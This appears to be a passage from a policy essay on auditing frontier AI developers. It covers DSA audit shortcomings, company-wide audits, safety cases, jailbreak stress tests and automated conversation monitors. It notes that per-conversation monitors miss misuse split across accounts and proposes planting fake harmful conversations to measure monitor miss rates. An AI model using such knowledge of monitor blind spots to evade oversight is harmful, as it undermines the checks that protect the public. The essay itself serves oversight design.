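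The terms of the audits caused some of these problems. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook's contract with its auditor, EY, excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, so Facebook itself defined the unclear legal terms. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no assurance of any kind on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Those systems choose what millions of people see, so they are the main way small effects add up on a platform.

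*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) argues that the methods auditors took from finance are poorly suited to recommendation systems. Financial auditors can usually assume that a control that works today will work tomorrow unless somebody changes it, but a recommendation system keeps changing in response to its users. The paper recommends that auditors create simulated users and record what the system shows them. It cites research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's documents could easily have missed this. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of audit reports on 19 services, found that even checking what companies disclose has proved difficult.

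Auditors also withheld judgement where it would have been most useful. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members that they should often give no opinion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the company over it, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the advice and criticised how X had assessed its risks. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired a new auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. X might have had other reasons for the change, but the DSA doesn't stop a company from replacing a critical auditor.

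*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, in late 2026, many auditors again declined to judge areas under investigation. Several companies had also changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to tell whether the risks have grown. But FTI again reached firm conclusions. It rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

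FTI's reports are good evidence that an auditor can judge whether a company has dealt with a systemic risk. The other reports suggest that most auditors won't do so unless the law specifies what to measure and forbids skipping the difficult parts. If an AI law simply required an audit of "total risk", auditors would probably describe procedures again instead of judging the risk.

The European Union's detailed audit rules under the DSA describe audits as "one among several sources of information" for regulators. Approved outside researchers can also request a company's data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. An auditor who only checked whether each summary was accurate would not detect that effect. American frontier-AI laws could usefully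 include a similar right of access.

### Audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company instead of the model. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system and wrongly applies the result to the whole. In their view, risk comes from how software, computing hardware and company decision-making interact, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

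Suppose the invented developer has a second team, which sells an agent that orders laboratory supplies. The laboratory model's team finds that the model gives good advice but can't buy anything. The agent's team finds that the agent can buy things but is weak in biology. Both reports are accurate, yet a customer can connect the two products in an afternoon. An auditor of the whole company would see both files and could ask whether anyone had tested the combination.

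A company-wide audit is well suited to finding risks that fall between teams or come from many copies of a model running inside the company. It covers little outside the company, so it would miss a fault shared by customers of several developers, or a three-stage attack that uses three companies' models. It could also become a review of policies and organisation charts, as many audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) did.

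Someone also has to combine the risks from different developers. If 10 developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Each developer might persuade its auditor that 1% was acceptable, while the public faced a risk of nearly 10%. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the state's emergency management agency will publish combined information about safety incidents every year from 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require similar federal reports. These reports would count past incidents, but the risk of a first catastrophe has to be estimated from the developers' assessments. Federal officials could at least try to combine the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

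### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove it is dangerous.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. For biological misuse of a chatbot, the main claim might be that the model will add less than one successful attack in five years. The developer could support it with three estimates:

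attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 extra attacks per year

That is one extra attack in ten years, well within the claim. A safety case is the most promising of these methods for estimating aggregate risk because its calculation includes the number of attempts, which a capability evaluation leaves out. The calculation also gives the auditor specific estimates to check. She can test the share of attempts that get past the safeguards by attacking them, and check the added chance of success by examining the evaluations, but she may find that the figure of 1,000 attempts is little more than a guess.

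Small errors in such a calculation multiply. If each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 27 times the calculated one, or 2.7 extra attacks a year. The developer should therefore give a range for each estimate and show how the conclusion changes across that range.

The developer writes the safety case, so it may collect reasons for a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the danger that destroyed it, partly because the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An auditor could guard against this by having a separate team write the strongest possible case that the model is dangerous. Even then, the safety case would cover only the risks that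 somebody thought to include.

### Stress tests

A bank can look healthy in an ordinary year and still fail in a recession, so since the 2008 financial crisis the US Federal Reserve has tested large banks against hypothetical recessions. Because the banks face the same recession, officials can add up the losses and see whether many banks would be in trouble at once. This makes stress tests especially useful for finding faults that several companies share.

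For AI, a regulator could imagine that someone publishes a jailbreak on a Friday evening and that it works on models from three developers. Each developer would have to show, ideally in a live exercise, how quickly it could respond. If 100 dangerous requests an hour got through at each company until it fixed the problem, the results might be:

| Developer | Hours to fix the problem | Dangerous requests answered |
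|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 500 |
| B | 20 | 2,000 |
| C | 60 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 8,500 |

A compliance auditor might find that all three had an incident plan, as promised. The exercise would show that C was responsible for about 70% of the danger and that the total would fall to 3,000 if C could respond as quickly as A. Other scenarios could include the theft of a model's weights or a faulty update to a model that writes software for thousands of businesses.

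Stress tests work for banks because losses come in dollars and regulators can estimate them from records of past recessions. AI has no equivalent measure of harm and no similar records of catastrophes, so an auditor can't tell whether 6,000 dangerous answers would lead to no attacks or to several. Poorly chosen scenarios can also give false comfort. The American mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government had to rescue them in September 2008.

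Neither Illinois nor the federal bill requires stress tests of this kind. But if the FRONTIER Act passed, officials could expand the minimum requirements for IVO assessments to include a few scenarios common to all very large developers. They should keep some secret until the day of the exercise, so that companies can't prepare only for the scenarios being tested.

### What decision-level methods can still do

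Defenders of decision-level methods can answer that a developer doesn't have to sample, because software can check every conversation. In the earlier example of 10 harmful conversations in a billion, an automated monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would flag about 100,000 conversations, of which 9 would be harmful. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A company with a billion conversations can afford that, and Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts for dangerous behaviour by its models.

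This is a strong reply to the arithmetic but a weaker one to the premise that misuse may involve no decision that looks wrong. A monitor that reads conversations one at a time would miss the 40 innocent questions asked from several accounts. It also can't detect what people do with a model whose weights are public. A company that reads every conversation also takes away much of its users' privacy, including that of people who ask about an illness or a violent partner.

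Auditors can also make sampling work for rare events by creating the events themselves. An auditor could plant 300 invented harmful conversations among the real ones. If the monitor caught all 300, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1%, at least for conversations like the planted ones. Waiting for 300 real cases at the rate in the example would take 30 years.

Sampling is also a good way to measure common problems. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends that DSA auditors spot-check samples of content. It distinguishes samples taken before a platform removes anything, which show what people upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what other users will see. An AI auditor could similarly sample users' requests before the safeguards act and the model's answers afterwards. If one request in 10,000 seeks help with fraud, a sample of 100,000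 requests would contain about 10 of them. The sampled requests would also help a developer replace some of the guesses about attempted misuse in its safety case with data.

Several practices from hiring audits are worth copying. Auditors of AI models can define a measure before they collect the data, record outcomes, publish how much information is missing, and make companies document any claim to an exemption. A summary like the impact ratio wouldn't work for AI models, because no single figure can represent the risks of fraud, depression and biological weapons together. Control over how a model is used is also divided among the developer, the business that builds a product on it and the customer, whereas hiring audits assume that one company controls how the tool is used.

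Decision-level methods also cover people whom catastrophic-risk audits leave out. Scott and Jahangir note that Google's 2026 risk assessment added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm. If a chatbot encouraged one teenager to hurt herself, the case would fall far below the Illinois limit. An investigator could still read the conversation, check whether the safeguards worked, and search for other users who received similar answers.
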